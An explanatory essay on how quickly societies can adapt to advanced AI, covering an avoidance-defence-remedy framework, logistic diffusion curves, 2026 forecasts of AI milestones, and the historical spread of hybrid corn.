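# How Fast Societies Can Adapt Before Transformative AI Arrives

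## What does it mean for a society to adapt to advanced AI, and how is its speed measured?

Societal adaptation to AI means changing the world around AI systems so that they do less harm. A bank adapts when it trains its staff to recognise machine-written fraud, and a country adapts when it hardens its power grid against automated attacks or rewrites its liability law. Many plans for handling advanced AI depend on voters coming to understand the technology, firms patching their software, or legislatures acting. Such changes take time because they require thousands of institutions or millions of people to do something new. AI powerful enough to transform the economy may arrive first, and some forecasters expect it in only a few years.

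In 1922, the sociologist William F. Ogburn introduced the idea of "cultural lag" to describe this mismatch. His classic example, according to the encyclopedia article *Cultural Lag*, was the car, which could travel much faster well before the customs and institutions of road building had adjusted. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* calls such adjustments "social inventions", which seldom come at once. A plan with a deadline needs an estimate of how long institutions lag, and nobody can make one without first settling what has to change and by when.

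### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

Most of these plans take the arrival of transformative AI as their deadline. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition leaves much to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing the technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide in 2016. AI-centred surveillance or weapons could count too, if they became the main driver of a change that large. The threshold is very high,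 and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

Forecasters often ask about something narrower than transformative AI, because a forecasting question needs an outcome that a judge can check on a given day. No one could have named the day the industrial revolution happened, and transformative AI would be similarly hard to date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise the usual substitutes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which is defined by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this definition so diluted that the forecast reveals little about effects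 on society, since a system can pass the bar exam without being able to practise law.

A forecast date is of little use unless we know which milestone it refers to, because a milestone used as a stand-in for transformative AI can arrive before or after it. AI may do very well on exams years before it becomes transformative. High-level machine intelligence, a survey milestone meaning AI that does most human professions at least as well as a typical human, could instead come after transformative AI because, as Karnofsky pointed out, AI might transform the world through a few domains, such as scientific research, while remaining poor at others.

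Karnofsky's short definition concerns an effect on society, while the detailed one mostly concerns what AI can do. If firms and governments take decades to absorb AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, then effects such as the loss of most office jobs would come decades after the capability, and people would have that long to prepare. They would not have that long to prepare for misuse, because one criminal group can put a new model to work within a week of getting it, while defending against that group may require every hospital in a country to change.

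### Changing the AI and changing everything else

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability", where diffusion means that the capability becomes available to various users. This definition fits the problem best. It holds fixed what the AI can do and who has it, and covers only changes to the rest of society.

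Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, and somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, whether on purpose or by accident. That use leads to an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact that one might count in lives, money or damage to national security. A company acts on development or diffusion when it declines to build a dangerous capability, trains its model to refuse certain requests, or releases the model in stages. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures capability-modifying. Adaptation acts on the later steps. Avoidance reduces harmful use, defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the impact once the harm has happened.

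The framework's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes messages to particular employees in order to get into a company's systems. Suppose a new general-purpose model lets the criminal automate the messages, and the target makes weapons. Avoidance makes the attack harder or less worthwhile to attempt. The company keeps staff names and contact details out of easy reach, and the state builds a credible threat of punishment, which counts as avoidance because it deters the crime. Defence makes an attempted attack more likely to fail. The company trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspect emails, and limits sensitive files to a handful of people who need a colleague's approval to open them. Remedy reduces the harm if the criminal gets in and tries to sell the weapon plans to a foreign government. False documents on the company's servers would make the stolen files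 less useful. The home government could also make it less attractive for engineers to go and work for the buyer, who may need their unwritten know-how to make sense of the plans. For an ordinary financial scam, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi's shorter account of the framework, suggests insurance or compensation for the victims.

The split resembles the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Bernardi and colleagues support both kinds of measure, but they expect capability-modifying ones to become less effective over time. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, so regulators would have to supervise more and more developers. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.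 Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Blocking a capability also prevents its beneficial uses.

This is a strong argument that societies will need to adapt, but it does not show that they can do so in time. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place. They also apply their definition of adaptation inconsistently in one case. Their defences against a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers include work to make AI systems act as people wish, which is not adaptation by their own definition because it changes the AI.

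They describe adapting as a repeating cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, finding and comparing possible responses, then carrying some out and checking whether they work. They call a society's capacity to run this cycle its resilience. Other writers use the word differently, and the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) points to a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adapting, which may mean replacing it. After an attack on its network, a hospital copes by restoring the network and adapts by learning to treat patients without it. Because the steps of the cycle largely follow one another, each adds to the time adaptation takes, and a count of how many hospitals have adopted a response covers only the last step.

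### Four senses of "adapting"

How long a measure takes depends more on what kind of thing has to change than on where on the chain the measure acts (avoidance, defence or remedy). People use "adapting" for at least four kinds of change.

Starting to use a new tool is usually the easiest kind of adaptation. A manager decides to buy a phishing filter, the company installs it, and nobody else has to behave differently.

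Reorganising work around a tool takes longer, because it involves trial and error and because much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish adoption, the decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the broader social process by which its use spreads, which may require new company structures, norms and laws. Bernardi and colleagues use "diffusion" in a narrower sense. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned the whole factory around them, which took decades. A firm that makes two people approve all access to a sensitive file is attempting a similar reorganisation on a small scale.

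Changing behaviour or norms requires many people to act differently, often while others watch. For example, an employee who phones the boss to check an odd payment request has to trust that the boss will not take offence, and an organisation cannot create that trust by buying something.

Changes to law or infrastructure can take years of drafting, bargaining and building, but the visible change may be abrupt because a parliament can bind everyone on a single date. A public compensation scheme for fraud victims would be one example.

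Large adaptations combine all of these. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* credits seatbelts, airbags, speed limits, safety campaigns and new norms about drink-driving. These changes happened at different speeds, so a planner who wants a date for society's adaptation to the car has to pick one of them.

### The logistic curve and the 10–90 time

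For each sense of adapting, one can count the share of people, firms or countries that have made the change and plot that share against time. The result is a diffusion curve, and it often has the shape of a stretched S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat at the end. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share that has changed by time t, and e is the constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share at which the change settles. The midpoint t0 is the date when p reaches half of K and the curve is steepest. The growth rate r determines how steep the curve is.

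In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues derive the curve from a growth term and a damping term, so that p rises at the rate r × p × (1 − p/K). While p is small, the bracket is close to 1 and adoption grows exponentially, as it would if each adopter won over others at a steady rate. As p approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows, because few people remain to win over.

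Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(p / (K − p)) = r(t − t0)

The ratio inside the logarithm compares those who have changed with those who have yet to. When K is 100% it is simply the odds of adoption, and its logarithm, the log-odds, rises by r every year. Two observations are therefore enough to find r, provided that one knows K. With a share p1 at time t1 and p2 at time t2:

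r = [ln(p2 / (K − p2)) − ln(p1 / (K − p1))] / (t2 − t1)

The growth rate r determines the 10–90 time, which is how long the curve takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Over that span the ratio goes from 1 to 9 up to 9 to 1, so its logarithm rises from −ln 9 to ln 9, a distance of 2·ln 9, or about 4.39. Since the logarithm rises by r per year, the 10–90 time is 4.39/r years. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, credit the measure to Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who proposed it in 1979 for the time one technology takes to replace another.

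For a ceiling of 100%, growth rates translate as follows.

| Growth rate r (per year) | Odds multiply each year by | Fastest pace, at the midpoint | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 points a year | 44 years |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 5 points a year | 22 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 12.5 points a year | 8.8 years |
| 1 | 2.7 | 25 points a year | 4.4 years |
| 2 | 7.4 | 50 points a year | 2.2 years |

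The choice of 10% and 90% is a convention. *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (Levinson, 2026) compares it with other rules for marking the rapid phase of a logistic curve. One, based on the curve's third derivative, sets the limits at 21% and 79%, which makes the same change look about 40% shorter. Published durations are comparable only if they use the same rule.

Suppose, for example, that a government wants every hospital to be able to run for a week with its computer network down. In year 0, 20% of hospitals can do it, and in year 4, 50% can. If all of them will eventually be able to, K is 100%. The odds have risen fourfold, from 20:80 to 50:50. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, by four years gives an r of about 0.35, which corresponds to a 10–90 time of 12.7 years. The share of hospitals that can do it would pass 90% a little after year 10. If criminals obtained a dangerous new capability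 in year 6, two-thirds of hospitals would be ready.

Suppose that 40% of hospitals are too small or too poor ever to manage it, so that K is 60%. The same two counts then give ratios of 20:40 and 50:10, a tenfold rise, which means a growth rate of 0.58 and a 10–90 time of 7.6 years. The change is faster by both measures, but it is nearly over by year 5 and leaves two in five hospitals permanently exposed, so a 10–90 time reported without the ceiling can badly mislead.

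### What the 10–90 time does not cover

In year 4, nobody knows the ceiling, K. Sandberg and colleagues show that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the midpoint. They construct a family of S-curves that stay purely exponential up to half of their ceilings, so before that point even perfect measurements cannot distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. They also fit logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded, and the estimated midpoint kept landing close to the date of the forecast until the true midpoint had come. Real forecasts have failed similarly. A July 2020 paper predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. The growth rate and the 10–90 time are much safer for describing completed changes than for predicting changes in progress.

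They also omit the wait before take-off. A logistic curve has no starting point, because it gets closer to zero the further back you trace it but never reaches it. Real changes do have a start, and many barely spread for years afterwards. The sixteen energy technologies that Bento and Wilson studied took 22 years on average to get from regular commercial production to 2.5% of their potential adopters. Rogers (2003) describes a longer delay in *Diffusion of Innovations*. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four ships bound for India. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point. The British Navy adopted citrus juice 194 years later, in 1795, and scurvy disappeared from its ships at once. A 10–90 time for the navy would be close to zero because it would leave out that delay.

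Some changes never take off. Rogers opens the book with a two-year campaign to persuade the villagers of Los Molinas, in Peru, to boil their drinking water. The local health worker concentrated on 21 families and visited each between fifteen and twenty-five times. She persuaded eleven of the village's two hundred families. Local custom held that boiled water was for the sick, so healthy people who drank it would have been breaking a norm. A failed campaign like this has no adoption curve to fit, so average adoption times exclude it. For instance, all sixteen of Bento and Wilson's technologies had reached the mass market. An average taken from successes estimates how long a change takes if it happens, so a planner also needs to estimate how likely it is to happen.

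Finally, the logistic curve doesn't allow for adoption to fall, as it can when staff forget their phishing training, a hospital drops its drills because money is tight, or a new government repeals a law. A count of adopters also doesn't show how much they use what they have adopted, so a hospital with backup radios in a cupboard counts the same as one that practises with them every month. The important figure for a protective measure is how many hospitals can still cope on the day of the attack, which a survey from five years earlier may not show.

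## How much time do current forecasts leave?

Forecasts made in 2026 leave anywhere from a few months to several decades. In November, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027. In the spring, the median expert on a standing panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does better than most professionals at desk work, in 2050. Averaging the two dates would be a mistake because they concern different events and rest on different assumptions.

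### The forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A SAR is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

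The group had been much less sure in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave forecasts for a lower milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI that the leading AI company would give up its human software engineers to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that even this milestone would come after October 2070. Twelve weeks later, all of them expected the harder milestone in 2027.

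They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and its researchers guessed that much of the speed-up came from using AI to build AI.

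METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, so Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had used a version of their model that gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a SAR will arrive.

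| What the method extends | Resulting date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| The recent rise in AI's research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Workers' own reports of how much AI multiplies their output, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing boost to research from each extra point on a general index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
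| The group's full simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The simulation gives the earliest date partly because it lets each advance in automation speed up the next, which the straight-line method leaves out. The date moves later if its runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on information from one company, and workers may overrate how much AI helps them.

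Outsiders can check very little of that information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. LessWrong forum user dprkay redrew METR's public chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade.

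METR's estimate of the overall speed-up is also uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the true figure is 1.3, then by the same arithmetic AI accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.2. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and it would remove most of the reason for moving the forecast.

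Mowshowitz replies that METR could publish only part of its argument, and that METR implies the full case is stronger. The acceleration is also clearer when the chart includes unreleased models. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it. These are fair points, and the report is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up and that AI is helping, but it cannot support a forecast accurate to within a few months. Lifland and colleagues concede that they published in haste and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusion.

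### The forecast of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

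The year in that answer, 2050, therefore applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions do not combine exactly. For an expert who held all the median views, the chance that AGI has arrived would pass 50% only after 2050.

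The definition is demanding. The AI must be commercially available and able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An AI that met the standard in every occupation except judging would not qualify.

The panel also has to agree that all this has happened, because LEAP asks for the probability that more than half of its panellists will say that AGI exists. In an earlier question, from 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually pick each scenario as the best match. The institute mistakenly reported these shares as probabilities. Someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" and someone 99% sure of it would both have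 answered 30%. The institute corrected its report in December 2025 after critics pointed this out. The AGI question avoids this error by asking for a probability directly.

Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario had AI completing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a human eight hours, which left no option for people who expected less. A researcher at the institute replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that the panellists understood this. That is a reasonable defence, but wording can change people's answers enormously. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, and at one in 15 million when they answered in odds and were shown examples of rare events. The researcher thought this problem was peculiar to very small probabilities and said that LEAP was testing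 for framing effects. A date as far from certain as 2050 is less sensitive to wording, but a planner should still expect a less demanding definition to bring it forward by years.

### Other dates, and why they differ

Several other forecasts fall near 2027. In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. In February, Thomas Kwa, writing in METR's *Notes*, used a model with only eight parameters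 to forecast 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Legg | November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
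| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Kwa, at METR | February | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | AGI by LEAP's definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | AGI by LEAP's definition | 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. A SAR has to master one line of work, in companies whose tasks are already digital, while LEAP's AGI has to master every desk job at an acceptable price. But this difference explains less of the gap than it seems to. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and in pure ability that is a higher bar than LEAP's 90th percentile. If both groups agreed about how AI develops, they would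 expect the harder milestone later.

Forecasts disagree mostly about what happens once AI does AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. The loop fades if any link is weak, but if every link is strong, progress keeps accelerating even when the supply of chips does not grow, and the step from automating research to automating nearly everything else could take months.

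Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but only somewhat raise the chance of runaway acceleration afterwards. A doubling of speed without a shortage of compute is evidence against economists who expected such a shortage to slow research immediately. A shortage could still slow research later, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, however many they have. Some better algorithms may also show their advantage only in larger training runs. METR did not expect such a bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the question.

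Forecasters also give different weight to obstacles outside AI companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores or from automation at Anthropic reveals little about occupations where results take years to appear or where much of the work is dealing with other people. LEAP's panellists had to consider every occupation, and their answers can also account for wars, regulation and commercial failure. The AI Futures forecasts assume by design that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they provide no evidence that a slowdown would fail.

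The LEAP survey closed six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Some panellists would probably give earlier dates today, but the panel's past answers suggest that its forecasts may not change much. LEAP asked about AI's impact on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart, and 74% of the people who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-point scale.

### How fast AI's abilities are growing

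Many forecasts rely on METR's measure of an AI model's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a task took a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

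*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled a little less than twice a year, growing about threefold a year. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At the current pace, the horizon would reach a human working year, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028. With a doubling time of seven months, it would get there in mid-2030.

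Errors in the level of the trend matter little. METR (2026) estimated in March that noise in the measured human completion times might inflate the best models' time horizons, and that a correction could cut them by about 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%. At the current rate of growth, horizons would recover from a 30% cut in under two months and from a 60% cut in under five. Errors in the shape of the trend would matter more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This helps explain some of the earlier growth, but the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular for longer tasks, where the best models' horizons now lie.

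It is much less clear that a 27-hour software task resembles 27 hours of somebody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. Employees usually get vaguer instructions and know far more about the context of their work. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models on such work by automatically rewarding correct answers.

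Kinniment and colleagues also tried some less tidy tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to judge, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at work that is hard to score, but these results are directly relevant to the 2027 forecast, because a SAR would need to judge which research is worth doing.

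Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap between AI's benchmark performance and its success at real work is already large and is growing. He compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of only a year and a half if real-world ability also doubled every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, and at that slower pace the delay keeps getting longer.

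Naam discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The second objection is serious, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no AI could score above 80% on tasks of any length. Impossible tasks could make the internal horizon look very short, but it is less clear why they would also make it grow slowly. Four months of data are too few to establish a growth rate, but they are a good reason not to treat METR's trend as a forecast of when AI will do whole jobs.

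### How the forecasters have done so far

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In its spring survey, LEAP asked participants to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was already within the range of the expert and superforecaster predictions, with more than seven months of the year left.

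In the same panel, the median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it has already passed eight hours.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored a larger set of forecasts covering 18 months. By his scoring, superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Todd had expected faster progress than most, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand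 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Leaders of AI companies erred slightly the other way, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered an extreme scenario, also did well. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Its revenue figure for the largest AI company in September 2026 was too low, at $38 billion a year. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

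This record gives some reason to bring LEAP's dates forward, but it is narrow. Todd scored a handful of short-range questions, mostly about mathematics, software and sales, and graded some of his own predictions. People who underestimate AI at mathematics may still be right about how long AI will take to master every office occupation. Forecasters have done better on slower-moving matters. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The share of work tasks done with AI's help reached 5.7% at the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4%. That error is much smaller than the errors on benchmarks.

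Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Weeks later a model was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR's highest figure for a public model was 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks, so the January forecast now looks quite good.

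### When a capability exists and when it changes society

All the dates in the table of forecasts are for when AI will be able to do something. The closest thing to a forecast of transformative AI comes from a different LEAP question, which asked experts how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that orders technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level above that, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans. The last two add up to about a one-in-three chance that, within 14 years, AI will change society at least as much as agriculture did.

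That is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that follows from the same survey. The difference may be partly statistical, since one figure is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up, and the other comes from medians. But the answers are also consistent with AI transforming society before it can do every desk job.

A SAR could exist for some time without changing anything outside the company that built it. The public might not even know about it, since METR needed unusual access to establish that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and could not publish most of its evidence. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. A plan to prevent that theft must be in place before the SAR exists, so their forecast leaves at most 13 months to prepare one. Plans to retrain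 office workers aren't needed until employers start replacing them with AI, and economists and forecasters disagree about how long that will take once AI can do the work.

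## How long have new technologies taken to spread?

Iowa's farmers took about four years to switch nearly all their corn to a new kind of seed. On average, technologies have reached a country about four decades after their invention. These figures measure different stages, and a plan that needs people to adopt something new may have to allow time for both its arrival and its spread.

### Hybrid corn

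*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) traced how one innovation spread across American farms, and economists still treat it as the starting point for measuring diffusion. Breeders make hybrid seed by pollinating corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years, then crossing the resulting weak inbred lines to get plants that yield more than ordinary corn. In 1918, Donald Jones, a Connecticut researcher, proposed a practical way to produce the seed, but it did not go on sale in large quantities until the early 1930s.

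Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the yearly share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He chose each curve's ceiling by eye, trying different values on graph paper until the points fell on a straight line. His growth rates convert to the following times for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

| State | Growth rate r | 10–90 time | Reached 10% of ceiling | Reached 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
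|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1.02 | 4.3 years | 1936 | 1940 | 100% |
| Indiana | 0.91 | 4.8 years | 1937 | 1942 | 100% |
| Kansas | 0.45 | 9.8 years | 1940 | 1950 | 94% |
| Alabama | 0.51 | 8.6 years | 1948 | 1956 | 80% |
| Tennessee | 0.34 | 12.9 years | 1943 | 1956 | 80% |

Tennessee started five years before Alabama and finished at about the same time. The time taken varied even more between districts, from about three years in part of Minnesota to 15 in parts of Tennessee and Virginia.

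The South started planting hybrid corn late mainly because it had no good hybrids to plant. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season and pests might do badly in Georgia, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Seed companies went first where they could sell the most seed at the least cost, and most southern research stations produced little of use until the mid-1940s. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) cautions against blaming southern farmers for being slow without considering this.

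Once good seed was available, how quickly farmers switched to hybrid corn depended largely on how much money they could make from it. Hybrids yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, which meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yielded 50 bushels, but only 3 or 4 on land that yielded 20. Farmers with more acres of corn gained more in total. Large gains were also easier to notice, which mattered because almost all farmers planted hybrids on only part of their land in the first year and compared the results.

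Sociologists had attributed early adoption to personality, education and social standing. Griliches accepted that these might determine which farmer in a district went first, but thought they mostly averaged out between regions. He conceded that his data could not easily separate the effects of poor corn land from those of poor farmers, since the two usually went together. The best evidence for his view comes from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where hybrid corn spread slowly and the land was poor but the farmers were not especially poor.

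A severe drought in 1936 may also have persuaded some farmers to switch. It hit western Iowa and eastern Nebraska hard but largely spared Indiana and western Ohio, and *The 1936 Corn Belt Drought and Adoption of Hybrid Corn* uses that contrast to study how farmers adapted. But the drought cannot have been essential for farmers to switch quickly, because adoption grew about as fast in northern Indiana as in western Iowa.

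The ceilings are the least reliable part of the results. In 1957 Griliches put Louisiana's at 53% and Mississippi's at 60%. Three years later he expected the South to settle at 70–80%, so the 10–90 times for some southern states may be too short.

Iowa is still a useful benchmark for a fast change. A protective measure that has reached 10% of its eventual users today would reach 90% in early 2031 at Iowa's pace and in late 2039 at Tennessee's. Both dates are earlier than the median expert's date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would arrive before either.

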